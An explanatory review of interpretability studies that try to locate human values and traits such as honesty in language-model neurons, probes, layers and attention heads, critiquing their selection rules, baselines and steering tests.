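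- **CGVST**, which Su and colleagues take from work by Song and colleagues on task-specific neurons, looks at how gradients vary at a few special tokens, such as separators in the prompt. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the model.

ValueLocate takes less computation than methods like QRNCA, which calculates gradients at several activation levels for every prompt. It also shifted the value scores further in most comparisons. But LPIP requires a token to explain and QRNCA requires a correct answer, and a question about whether to lend a friend money has neither. Su and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the methods, so these methods may have done worse because they didn't suit the task, more than because of any weakness in attribution itself.

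Evidence from factual questions also suggests that a neuron's activity is a poor guide to its influence. Yu and Ananiadou removed ten neurons at a time from Llama-7B, which originally gave the correct token an average probability of 21.5 percent. Removing the ten with the highest LPIP scores reduced this to 9.2 percent, while removing the ten with the largest activations raised it slightly, to 22.9 percent. Chen and colleagues also found that editing highly active neurons in Llama-2-7B affected unrelated questions as much as the questions used to choose the neurons.

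Both experiments selected neurons by the size of their activations rather than by a difference between two kinds of text, so they don't test ValueLocate's rule directly. But the likely explanation for their results, that a neuron's effect depends on the direction it writes as well as on its activation, also applies to ValueLocate, which doesn't use that direction.

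## Choosing neurons by the direction they write

Training fixes the direction each neuron writes, so a researcher can read it from the model's parameters without running any prompts. A second kind of search therefore starts from a value vector, a direction in the residual stream that separates text expressing a value from text that doesn't, and picks the neurons whose output directions lie along that vector. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) search this way in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*. Their method, NeVA, uses one vector per value in each layer. Han and colleagues use two, one from the answers a model gives without instruction and one from the answers it gives when told to prioritise the value.

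### Why the output direction matters

A feed-forward block adds the sum *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*w*ₙ to the residual stream, with one term per neuron. The dot product of this sum with *v*, a value vector scaled to length 1, measures how far the block moves the stream toward the value:

output · *v* = *a*₁(*w*₁ · *v*) + *a*₂(*w*₂ · *v*) + … + *a*ₙ(*w*ₙ · *v*)

Neuron *i* therefore contributes *a*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ · *v*), which is its activation times the length of its output direction times the cosine of the angle between that direction and the value vector. The cosine is 1 if the two directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A neuron with an activation of 2 and an output direction of length 1 moves the stream 1 unit toward the value if the angle is 60 degrees, and 1 unit away from it if the angle is 120 degrees. At 90 degrees it doesn't move the stream along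 the value vector, however active it is.

The same sum shows how a value vector builds up through the network. Let *d*ˡ be the average stream after layer *l* on texts that express the value, minus the average on the other texts, and write Δ for the same difference in any other quantity. Every layer adds its output to the stream, so

*d*ˡ = *d*ˡ⁻¹ + Δ*A*ˡ + Δ*a*₁*w*₁ + Δ*a*₂*w*₂ + … + Δ*a*ₙ*w*ₙ

where Δ*A*ˡ comes from the attention block. Neuron *i*'s share is Δ*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ. It helps to build the vector only if its average activation differs between the two sets of text and its output direction has some component along the vector. ValueLocate checks a version of the first condition, by counting how often a neuron fires. NeVA and Han and colleagues' method check only the second.

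### NeVA's probes

Yang and colleagues took the matched pairs that Jin and colleagues had written, 100 for each of the ten basic values, and trained a separate linear probe for each value and layer. The probe reads the residual stream *h* at the last token of a text and estimates the probability that the text expresses the value:

*P* = σ(*W* · *h* + *b*)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and *b* is a constant. *W* has one weight for each number in the stream, so it is itself a direction, and NeVA uses it as the value vector. (Yang and colleagues call a neuron's output direction its "value vector", a term that has nothing to do with Schwartz.)

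NeVA keeps a probe only if it is more than 95 percent accurate on held-out texts. The researchers split the pairs 7:3, leaving 30 pairs (60 texts) for this test, so a probe can get at most two texts wrong. If the texts were independent, a probe with a true accuracy of 90 percent would pass about one time in 20, and one with a true accuracy of 97 percent would fail about one time in four. The filter therefore removes poor probes fairly reliably but is too coarse to rank the good ones.

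Two equally accurate probes could point in different directions and rank the neurons differently, because a probe has far more weights than there are training texts. Training several probes on different subsets of the text pairs and comparing their top neurons would show how much the selection depends on the training texts.

Yang and colleagues checked what each probe represents by finding the tokens it promotes most strongly. The stimulation probe promotes "adventure" and the conformity probe promotes "compliance". But nine of the top ten tokens for universalism are forms of the word "universal", and the tenth is "compassion". A neuron that promotes "universal" in unrelated phrases, such as "universal remote control", could therefore rank high for universalism.

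In each layer whose probe passes, NeVA calculates the cosine between *W* and every neuron's output direction. It keeps the neurons with the largest absolute cosines, usually the top 3 percent. Those with positive cosines are "value-aligned" and those with negative cosines are "value-opposed". In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 3 percent is 430 neurons per layer, compared with at most 57 for ValueLocate in a Llama model of the same size. NeVA edits layers 11 to 26 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so it selects nearly 6,900 neurons for each value if every probe in those layers passes.

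A list of aligned neurons doesn't by itself show which neurons promote the value. In gated models such as Llama and Qwen, an aligned neuron with a negative activation pushes the stream away from the value. The sign of the output direction is also arbitrary. Reversing both *w*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ, the input direction outside the gate, flips the signs of the activation and the output direction. The neuron's output stays the same and the model behaves identically, but the neuron's label changes from aligned to opposed. NeVA's editing rule accounts for this by using the sign of the current activation as well as the sign of the cosine.

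### Two vectors and the plane between them

Han and colleagues calculate each value vector by averaging the residual stream over all the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers that express the value, and subtracting the same average for answers that don't. This gives each value an intrinsic vector and a prompted vector in every layer.

A difference between averages can point in a very different direction from a probe. Suppose a value raises two numbers in the stream by 1 each, and for unrelated reasons the first number varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second with a standard deviation of 3. The difference between averages points at 45 degrees to each number. The best probe divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 4 and about 0.11, so it points within 2 degrees of the first number. A neuron that writes only to the second number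 would have a cosine of about 0.03 with the probe, even though the value changes both numbers equally.

Han and colleagues compared probe vectors with intrinsic vectors by adding each to the stream and giving the model Schwartz's questionnaire. The probes classified answers with an F1 score of about 0.95 (1 is perfect), but they steered the model less strongly than the intrinsic vectors did. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the intrinsic vectors raised the target value's score by 1.45 points on average, compared with 0.88 for the probes. This suggests the direction that best detects a value is not always the best one to look for in neurons' outputs.

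Vectors computed from only the last five tokens of each answer also steered much less effectively than vectors computed from all the tokens, and in Llama they lowered the score. That could be a problem for NeVA, which reads only the last token. But NeVA's training texts are short and written to express or oppose a value, so their last token may carry more information about that value than the end of a long answer.

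Han and colleagues project every neuron's output vector onto the plane spanned by the intrinsic and prompted vectors, then keep the 15 percent of neurons with the longest projections. The length of a projection shows how much of the output vector lies in the plane. Unlike NeVA's cosine, this measure also favours neurons with long output vectors, which is sensible if the aim is to find large contributions.

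They then sort these neurons by angle. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, finds the shared axis, which is the line in the plane along which the two vectors together extend furthest. The line at right angles to it captures the contrast between the two vectors. Its direction on the intrinsic vector's side is the intrinsic-unique axis, and the opposite direction is the prompted-unique axis. A neuron belongs to the class of its nearest axis if its projection lies within 30 degrees of that axis. Otherwise, it belongs to no class.

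For example, suppose the intrinsic vector has coordinates (4, 2) in the plane and the prompted vector (4, −2). The shared axis then points along (1, 0), the intrinsic-unique axis along (0, 1) and the prompted-unique axis along (0, −1). Five invented neurons, all with projections long enough to pass the first filter, would be sorted as follows:

| Neuron | Projection | Length | Nearest axis | Class |
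|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (0.30, 0.05) | 0.30 | shared, 9° away | shared |
| E | (0.10, 0.25) | 0.27 | intrinsic-unique, 22° away | intrinsic-unique |
| F | (0.05, −0.25) | 0.25 | prompted-unique, 11° away | prompted-unique |
| G | (0.20, 0.20) | 0.28 | two axes, both 45° away | none |
| H | (−0.30, 0.05) | 0.30 | intrinsic-unique, 81° away | none |

The class names are easy to misread because a neuron that wrote exactly along the intrinsic vector in this example would count as shared, since that vector is only 27 degrees from the shared axis. An intrinsic-unique neuron such as E writes mainly along the difference between the two vectors. If the two vectors were equally long and between 60 and 120 degrees apart, a neuron that wrote exactly along either of them would belong to no class.

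The shared axis is also biased toward the longer vector. If the prompted vector were three times as long as the intrinsic one and 60 degrees away from it, the shared axis would lie only 3 degrees from the prompted vector and 57 degrees from the intrinsic one. Scaling both vectors to the same length first would prevent this bias.

The arbitrary signs in gated models are a bigger problem for this method than for NeVA. The intrinsic-unique and prompted-unique axes are opposite ends of one line, so reversing a neuron's *u*ᵢ and *w*ᵢ moves it from one class to the other without changing what the model does. The same reversal would make neuron H a shared neuron. Han and colleagues classify neurons only in gated models. A researcher also needs to know whether a neuron's activation is usually positive or negative on the relevant text to tell whether it is intrinsic-unique or prompted-unique in these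 models.

### How many neurons would qualify by chance

Every direction has a top 3 percent of neurons, so NeVA would return a full list even for a meaningless vector. The important quantity is the size of the cosines, which the arithmetic below (from neither study) compares with what random output directions would produce.

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1 divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, or about 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B. Among 14,336 random neurons, the top 3 percent would have cosines above about 0.034 in size, and the largest would be about 0.06. A cosine of 0.035 could therefore easily arise by chance, but one of 0.2 would be too large for chance to explain. Yang and colleagues don't report the cosines of their neurons.

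Successful steering doesn't show that the listed neurons are specialised for a value, because a list of random neurons could also steer. Suppose the 430 neurons in one layer's list have random output directions of length 1. Their absolute cosines with the value vector average about 0.04. If an edit changes each neuron's activation by one unit, with the sign that moves the residual stream toward the value, the changes add up to about 17 units along the value vector. The parts perpendicular to that vector point in random directions and mostly cancel, leaving about √430, or 21 units. The total has a cosine of about 0.63 with the value vector, so the edit would be a noisy version of adding the vector itself, even though no neuron in the layer was specialised for the value.

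Comparing the result with the same edit on an equal number of randomly chosen neurons shows that the value vector matters, but not that the model itself uses the selected neurons for the value. The random neurons weren't chosen by their cosine with the vector, so editing them has much less effect in that direction.

Output directions are spread unevenly because a trained model uses some directions in the residual stream much more than others. Shuffling the labels, as for ValueLocate, would give a better baseline. If the top 3 percent of neurons for the real probe had no larger cosines than the top 3 percent for a probe trained on shuffled labels, the ranking would not be specific to the value.

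If output directions were random, half of the neurons would still get a label from Han and colleagues' three classes, a sixth of them in each class. A random projection is equally likely to point anywhere in the plane, and each class covers 60 degrees, 30 on either side of its axis, so the three classes cover 180 of the 360 degrees. The 30-degree rule is less strict than it sounds because it applies to the projection, not to the output direction itself. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose stream has 3,584 dimensions, a random projection would need only about 0.03 of the output vector's full length to be among the longest 15 percent, so most of what such a neuron writes would lie outside the plane.

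Han and colleagues found more shared neurons than neurons of either unique class, and this held when they varied the 15 percent filter from 1 to 30 percent and the angle from 15 to 45 degrees. Random directions would give equal numbers, so chance alone doesn't explain the result. But the shared axis may lie in a part of the stream that many neurons write to, whatever the topic. The group sizes are harder to judge. They counted between 5,663 and 36,929 shared neurons. Even the smaller figure is more than 1 percent of the model's roughly 530,000 neurons, so the counts are presumably totals across several values.

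### When the neuron isn't active

A rule based only on output directions can select a neuron that is never active on the relevant text. Suppose one neuron has a cosine of 0.20 with the benevolence vector but is active only on computer code, and another has a cosine of 0.05 but an average activation 4 units higher on benevolent texts than on others. NeVA would rank the first neuron higher, even though, if both output directions have length 1, it contributes nothing to the benevolence vector and the second contributes 0.2.

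ValueLocate can make the opposite mistake and select a neuron whose output direction is at right angles to the value vector. Selecting neurons by output direction can also recover those that ValueLocate misses because they fire on every prompt, if they write along that vector.

The two kinds of evidence are easy to combine. The score

Δ*a*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ · *v*)

measures how much neuron *i* adds to the value vector on the actual texts. It is large only if the neuron's activation changes with the value and its output points the right way. It also doesn't depend on the arbitrary sign, since reversing a gated neuron flips both factors. The extra cost is small, because the researchers already run the model on the two sets of text to find the vector. The score still leaves out effects through later layers, so an edit would have to confirm it.

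### What the chosen neurons respond to

A neuron picked by its output may respond to almost anything in its input. To find what the neurons respond to, Han and colleagues used an automated method that Bills and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in 2023. They ran each model on 50,000 excerpts of web text, each 64 tokens long, and recorded the ten that activated each neuron most strongly. They then had GPT-4o-mini describe what the ten excerpts had in common. For each value and class, they list the neurons with the longest projections.

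The lists for Qwen2.5-7B contain some convincing descriptions and some very odd ones:

| Value | Fits the value | Doesn't seem to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | religious communities (shared); legacy and the loss of history (prompted-unique) | the word "standard" (intrinsic-unique) |
| Security | danger, warnings and threats (prompted-unique) | names of organisations and researchers (shared) |
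| Power | authority and roles in organisations (intrinsic-unique) | words such as "daily" and "monthly" (shared) |
| Achievement | self-improvement and overcoming limits (prompted-unique) | Wikipedia formatting (intrinsic-unique) |
| Hedonism | food preparation (shared) | political scandals and crime (prompted-unique) |
| Self-direction | personal growth (prompted-unique) | Twitter posts and hashtags (prompted-unique); words such as "though" and "however" (shared) |
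| Benevolence | altruism and community service (prompted-unique) | immunology and cells (shared) |

Han and colleagues describe the shared neurons as highly interpretable and say that they reliably encode the central features of each value, but their list doesn't support this. It has 30 entries for shared neurons, three per value, and on a generous reading between 9 and 15 of them relate to the value. None of the three for achievement do; they respond to technical terms, to place names and other proper nouns, and to numbers and legal codes. Several neurons that the researchers cite as good examples in the accompanying discussion, such as one for security that responds to risk and system overload, are not in the list.

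Conformity and power also have the same three shared neurons, including the one for "daily" and "monthly". The two values are not neighbours on the value circle, and Qwen2.5-7B has over half a million neurons, so an exact match is surprising. Either the model represents the two values in almost the same plane or the table contains a copying error.

Across all the neurons that passed the filter, 8.7 percent of those in the top 1 percent of projections had a recognisable value meaning, compared with 5.0 percent of those in the top 30 percent. This is mild evidence that longer projections pick out more relevant neurons, though more than nine in ten selected neurons had no such meaning. Interpreting the 5 percent also requires knowing the share among neurons that the filter rejected, since a collection of web pages contains plenty of text about religion, danger and food.

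Han and colleagues conclude that prompted-unique neurons respond mostly to explicit value words, and intrinsic-unique neurons to situations where a value tends to matter. The list supports the first claim fairly well for values such as stimulation, where all three prompted-unique neurons respond to excitement or adventure. It gives little support to the second claim, since the three intrinsic-unique neurons for achievement respond to biomedical terms, technical jargon and Wikipedia formatting. The arbitrary signs may partly explain this, because they can mix the two classes.

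The method also limits what the descriptions can show. The 50,000 excerpts contain 3.2 million tokens, but GPT-4o-mini received only the ten excerpts where the neuron was most active. A neuron that activates most strongly on hashtags may still respond weakly but usefully to talk of independence in thousands of ordinary sentences. The ten excerpts also leave out text that makes the neuron's activation strongly negative, and in a gated model a strongly negative activation can change the residual stream as much as a strongly positive one.

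### Labels and causal roles

An accurate description of what activates a neuron may not describe how the neuron affects the output. A neuron that responds to "however" might write toward self-direction because the next clause often contains someone's own opinion. A neuron that responds to warnings might make the text more cautious, or it might only make the word "danger" more likely.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested how well such labels hold up under steering, for features rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most, then check the label by adding the feature's direction to the stream at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen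 instead tried many strengths, several features at once and random directions.

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on statements in which a model explains that it is only an AI. If the label also described what the feature causes, amplifying the feature should produce more disclaimers. Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5 percent of its answers to questions about its identity. At a steering strength of +500, about a third of the average norm of the residual stream over the prompts, it often spoke like a contemplative philosopher instead, and at +1,000 it gave no disclaimers.

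Only a minority of the philosophical answers in that example were fully coherent. A similar feature in Google's Gemma-2-2B gave a clearer result. Moderately suppressing it replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we" voice, and the text stayed coherent by every measure the researchers used. Such switches may be uncommon. A search of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent example, partly because the text broke down at the strengths where a switch might have appeared.

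Labels can also be poor guides to what features do as a group. In Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed the disclaimer feature and two others, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". When they suppressed any one of the three at a strength of −500, the model's recipe for tomato soup and its instructions for changing a tyre stayed intact. When they suppressed all three at the same strength, both filled with placeholder text.

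Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers for the three features together, but in only 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the stream by the same amount, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the damage. Nothing in the texts that most activated these features suggested that the model needed the features to write about soup.

These results apply to value neurons only by analogy, because adding a feature's direction changes the stream at every token, while amplifying a neuron only scales an existing activation. But Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also cite Huang and colleagues, who tested explanations of neurons directly and found little causal effect even for explanations with high confidence scores. They also cite Arad and colleagues, who found that features that respond strongly to a concept rarely produce it strongly.

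The security neuron that responds to "danger" and "warning" would be a good test case. A researcher could amplify it at several strengths while the model answers Maria's question about the job abroad. If the neuron represents the value of security, the model should more often advise her to keep her secure salary. The model should mention more risks but give the same advice if the neuron represents only the vocabulary.

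## Attention heads and layers

A language model has far fewer layers and attention heads than neurons (Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads), so researchers can test each layer and head separately. Most studies that compare layers find the strongest results in the middle of the network. However, they measure different things, and some measure where an edit works best, which may not be where the model represents a value.

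### The layers that different studies chose

Most of the neurons that Su and colleagues selected in Llama-3.1-8B lie near layer 15. Yang and colleagues edited neurons only within a range of layers. Han and colleagues found that value vectors steer a model most strongly when added in the middle layers.

*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also points to the middle layers, but for a different list of values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. Some of these are close to Schwartz's values, and equality is one of his examples of universalism. Satiety and rest are more like thirst, which he doesn't count as a value.

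For each value, GPT-4o wrote 800 short passages, half of them about the value, and scored each token's relevance to it from 0 to 6. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe in each layer of six models to predict these scores from the output of the feed-forward block. The correlation between the predicted scores and GPT-4o's scores rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle ones, and then fell or fluctuated.

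Dividing a layer's number by the total number of layers gives its relative depth, which makes models of different sizes comparable:

| Study | Model | Layers | Relative depth | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | around 15 | 47% | most of the selected neurons |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | 11–26 | 34–81% | probe accuracy and fluency |
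| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 9–24 | 32–86% | probe accuracy and fluency |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B (40 layers) | 11–30 | 28–75% | probe accuracy and fluency |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 14 in their main figures | 50% | strongest steering in the middle layers |
| Zhang and colleagues | six models | middle | middle | probe correlation with GPT-4o's scores |

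(Some researchers number layers from 0 and others from 1, so these percentages could be off by up to 4 points.)

The agreement is weaker than it looks because Yang and colleagues' range covers at least half of each network. Any study that located values between a third and three quarters of the way through would be consistent with it.

### Reading a value and using it

A probe can detect a value at a layer that plays no part in processing it. Suppose layer 10 writes a vector into the residual stream whenever a text is benevolent, and no later layer adds to that vector or removes it. A probe at layer 20 will also detect benevolence, because the vector is still in the stream.

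Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this problem because a feed-forward block's output contains only what that block wrote. But a block may write information that no later component reads. Their steering results show that a probe can read a value from the model's activations even when adding the probe's direction to them doesn't change the model's judgments. Steering changed the model's judgments of concrete events and its decisions, but not its judgments of abstract descriptions of a value, the kind of text on which they had trained the probes.

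Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values work as "stable anchors" in the model. A simpler explanation is that a passage explaining curiosity is so obviously about curiosity that steering can't change the answer. For concrete events, the researchers used only cases where the model wasn't already nearly certain.

Choosing a layer by how well it steers the model is problematic because the result also depends on the layers after it. An edit at layer 5 of a 32-layer model passes through 27 more layers, which can strengthen or counteract it. An edit at the last layer directly changes the next-token scores, so it can make the word "safe" more likely but is unlikely to change the reasoning behind any advice the model gives. The middle layers might therefore steer best even if every layer contained the same information about the value.

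Han and colleagues chose the layer with the highest average questionnaire score over ten steering strengths, from 1 to 10. They then chose the greatest strength that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than 5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B that strength was 4, so the average they used to choose the layer included several strengths they considered too damaging to use. The chosen layer is a good place for an edit, but the procedure doesn't measure how much information the layer contains about the value.

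Yang and colleagues' range mixes both kinds of evidence, since it begins where probes become accurate and ends where editing starts to make the text less fluent. They conclude that later layers handle wording more than values. This is plausible, but damage from an edit at layer 30 doesn't show that the layer lacks information about values.

A more direct test would be to measure how much each layer's own output adds along the value vector, then remove only that addition and check whether the model's answers change.

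### Why probe accuracy needs a baseline

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) studies cultural values on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which political scientists built from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from obedient to emancipative values and the other from sacred to secular ones. Each item in the benchmark describes a situation with two defensible options. For example, a student might have to choose between the career her parents want for her and the one she wants.

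One study trained probes on the residual streams of four open-weight models to predict which option each model would choose. Each axis had 60 items, and every item was used to test a probe trained on other items. The highest accuracy was 96.7 percent, for Google's gemma-2-9b-it on the emancipative axis. But Gemma chose the same side on 54 of the 60 items, so always guessing that side would score 90.0 percent, only four items fewer than the probe got right.

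| Model | Axis | Best layer | Relative depth | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the majority | Errors in 60: majority guess / probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b-it | emancipative | 40 | 95% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 6 / 2 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | secular | 37 | 88% | 93.3% | 63.3% | 22 / 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | emancipative | 3 | 8% | 68.3% | 51.7% | 29 / 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | secular | 27 | 75% | 71.7% | 55.0% | 27 / 17 |
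| a-vibe | emancipative | 32 | 89% | 78.3% | 55.0% | 27 / 13 |
| a-vibe | secular | 33 | 92% | 71.7% | 51.7% | 29 / 17 |
| T-lite | emancipative | 22 | 61% | 95.0% | 63.3% | 22 / 3 |
| T-lite | secular | 29 | 81% | 93.3% | 53.3% | 28 / 4 |

(A-vibe and T-lite are models from the Russian companies Avito and T-Tech.)

The difference from the baseline can also mislead, because no probe could beat a 90 percent baseline by more than 10 points. Gemma's probe did well on the emancipative axis, removing four of the six errors, but six items on the less common side are too few to show that it would work on new items. T-lite's probes are more convincing because they removed 86 percent of the errors on both axes and the two choices were more evenly balanced.

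Picking the best layer after seeing the results also inflates the accuracy. For Qwen3-8B on the emancipative axis, the best probe got 41 of 60 items right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 0.3 percent of the time, but with 36 independent layers, at least one would reach that score by chance about one time in ten. Neighbouring layers have similar residual streams, so the real chance is probably lower, but the peak is at layer 3, which is another reason to suspect luck. Choosing the layer on some items and measuring its accuracy on others would remove the bias.

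Most of Didenko and colleagues' probes work best much later in the network than Zhang and colleagues' probes, perhaps because the labels differ. Zhang and colleagues' probes detect a value in a passage the model has read, while Didenko and colleagues' probes predict the model's own choice, which should be easiest to detect just before the model gives it.

Didenko and colleagues also used activation patching to test causation. They took the difference between a model's average activations for its two kinds of choice, wrote that direction into the residual stream at one layer, and counted how often the choice flipped. In T-lite, the edit worked best at layers 13 and 14, where it flipped 91 percent of choices on the emancipative axis and 76 percent on the secular one. The probes for the same axes were most accurate later, at layers 22 and 29, probably because the choice is mostly settled by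 then, which makes it easy to read but harder to change.

In the other three models, the edit worked best at layer 0 or 2, but about as well at every other depth. Didenko and colleagues conclude that the value signal is already present at the embedding layer, where the model first turns tokens into vectors. But no attention head has run yet, so each position contains information only about its own token and can't represent what the situation is about. The residual stream carries an early edit forward to all later layers, so a flip shows only that the edit reached the output. Repeating the test with random directions of the same length would show how much of the effect depends on the value direction.

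### One probe for each head

Attention heads are a natural place to look for values because only they can move information from one token to another. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched six models for "value heads" tied to honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness and three traits of style (coherence, complexity and verbosity). None of these six dimensions is a Schwartz value.

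Schwartz lists honesty and helpfulness as examples of benevolence, in the sense of how much a person cares about being honest or helpful. Ma and colleagues measure honesty with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to an earthworm cut in half. A model can answer these questions incorrectly without caring any less about honesty.

The contrasts for the other four dimensions discussed here came from HelpSteer2, a collection of model answers rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and each style trait. Each contrast compared high-rated answers with low-rated ones.

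Ma and colleagues join each question to an answer, run the model on the combined text, and record every head's output at the last token. In Llama-3.1-8B this output, *x*, is a list of 128 numbers. A separate linear probe for each head estimates the probability that the answer is, for instance, honest. They rank the heads by their probes' accuracy on test texts and select the top 15 percent, or about 154 heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

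The next step tests whether the model needs those heads. Ma and colleagues multiply the heads' output by a small factor such as 0.001, which nearly silences them, and have the model answer the test questions. A second model, Qwen3-30B, then labels each answer honest or not, helpful or not, and so on. For comparison, they silence an equal number of randomly chosen heads. The figures below are the shares of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that received the positive label:

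| Dimension | Unmodified model | Random heads silenced | Selected heads silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Complexity | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Silencing the selected heads lowers honesty, helpfulness and coherence much more than silencing random ones. Over five random draws of heads, honesty averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The result for the selected heads is about three standard deviations below that average, so an unlucky random draw doesn't explain the gap.

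### The damage from random heads

Random masking reduced honesty by a third, though Ma and colleagues call its effect marginal. This drop was 43 percent as large as the one caused by masking the selected heads, compared with only 16 percent for helpfulness. Silencing 15 percent of a model's heads is evidently a severe edit, and part of the effect probably has nothing to do with honesty.

A smaller edit makes the helpfulness result harder to interpret. Silencing only the top 10 percent of heads, about 102, lowered helpfulness from 0.85 to 0.71, and silencing roughly 50 more lowered it to 0.34. The lower-ranked heads therefore accounted for more than twice the drop of the higher-ranked ones. Either probe accuracy is a poor guide to a head's importance, or damage accumulates until the model breaks down. Breakdown is plausible, since Ma and colleagues found that scores also fall sharply when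 they silence more than 25 percent of the heads at random.

The random control also does not match heads by layer. The heads selected for honesty and helpfulness are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads come from the whole network. If the model cannot write a sensible answer without its middle-layer heads, silencing them would lower the honesty score whatever they represent. Random heads from the same layers would be a fairer comparison.

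The scoring may add to the problem. In the prompts that Ma and colleagues published, the second model gets only the answer, not the question, so it may well label a garbled answer both dishonest and unhelpful. One person's honesty labels for 50 answers agreed moderately well with this model's (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Some evidence counts against general damage. In most cases, silencing a dimension's own heads lowered its score more than silencing another dimension's heads. Ma and colleagues also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text, on two collections of ordinary English. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia articles was 10.14 before any edit and stayed at 10.14 when they silenced either the selected heads or random ones.

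They conclude that the selected heads aren't involved in general language processing. But the three perplexity figures are identical to two decimal places in all four models, on both collections. An edit that removes a third of a model's honest answers should change its perplexity at least slightly. Most likely, the heads weren't silenced during this test, so it can't rule out general damage.

### Heads that respond but aren't needed

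When Ma and colleagues silenced the selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B, its complexity and verbosity scores hardly fell. They suggest that these traits depend on many heads across the network, and their probes did find more heads that could detect these traits. But the scores may also be insensitive to damage. Qwen3-30B labeled 90 percent of the unmodified answers verbose, and a damaged model that starts to ramble will still be verbose. The result also varies between models. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the selected heads lowered the complexity score to 0.62, compared with an average of 0.70 when random heads were silenced.

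Ma and colleagues also tried to strengthen each dimension by changing the heads' outputs:

*x* → *x* + *ασd*

Here *d* is the difference between a head's average outputs on positive and negative texts, *σ* is the standard deviation of its output along that direction, and *α* sets the strength. This intervention raised complexity from 0.71 to 0.78 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.76 to 0.86 in Yi-1.5-9B. The complexity heads thus respond to complexity and can shift it, but silencing them had no clear effect in either model.

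Honesty shows the reverse pattern. Silencing the honesty heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score by 47 points, but strengthening them raised it by only 3. TruthfulQA's test portion has about 163 questions, so the gain is roughly five answers and could easily be chance. Ma and colleagues say that the improvements held over five runs with random sampling, but repeating the same questions doesn't show that the gain would carry over to new ones.

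### How much the lists depend on the labels

The heads that a probe selects also depend on how the researcher divides the texts into positive and negative examples. Ma and colleagues first counted answers rated 4 for coherence as positive and those rated 0 or 1 as negative. When they kept only the 0s as negatives, the two groups became less balanced, and the new ranking of coherence heads had a correlation of only 0.24 with the old one. Silencing the top heads from the old ranking had lowered coherence from the unmodified model's 0.79 to 0.22, but silencing the top heads from the new ranking left it at 0.85.

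The helpfulness ranking was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.81, and both versions of the list lowered helpfulness to a similar level (0.34 and 0.37). The coherence result is probably another case of the baseline problem. If nearly all the texts are coherent, most heads can reach high accuracy by predicting "coherent", and small chance differences determine which heads rank highest.

### Overlap between heads

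Many of the selected heads serve more than one dimension. In Llama-3.1-8B, honesty and helpfulness share 89 of their roughly 154 heads, harmlessness and honesty share 95, and harmlessness and helpfulness share 86. Two random lists of that length would share about 23. Silencing the heads for any one of these dimensions therefore also affects the other two.

Ma and colleagues support their method for steering several dimensions at once with a mathematical argument. In it, they assume that most heads are specific to one value and only a few are shared, which doesn't fit the overlaps of 56 to 62 percent. They also assume that the directions within a shared head don't conflict much, which has better support. On average, the directions for honesty and helpfulness are 84 degrees apart, and those for harmlessness and honesty are 94 degrees apart. Both angles are close to 90 degrees, so adding one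 direction changes the other very little.

A head with 128 output numbers can represent several such directions. Silencing the head removes all of them at once, so a fall in honesty doesn't show that honesty is the head's main role. Removing only the part of the output that lies along the honesty direction would be a more precise test.

### Testing heads for Schwartz's values

A search for heads tied to the ten basic values could start from Jin and colleagues' matched pairs, with 60 test texts per value. But a probe that guesses at random has a 1.4 percent chance of classifying at least 65 percent of those texts correctly, so about 14 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would reach that accuracy by luck for each value. As with neurons, shuffling the labels would show how accurate a head's probe must be for luck to be an unlikely explanation.

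The texts would also have to separate neighbouring values, such as conformity and security. Honesty and helpfulness share more than half of their heads, so contrasting each value only with its opposite would probably produce ten very similar lists of heads. To test a list, researchers should silence its heads, score all ten values, and compare the results with those from silencing random heads in the same layers. If silencing the "tradition heads" lowered every score equally, they would not be specific to tradition.

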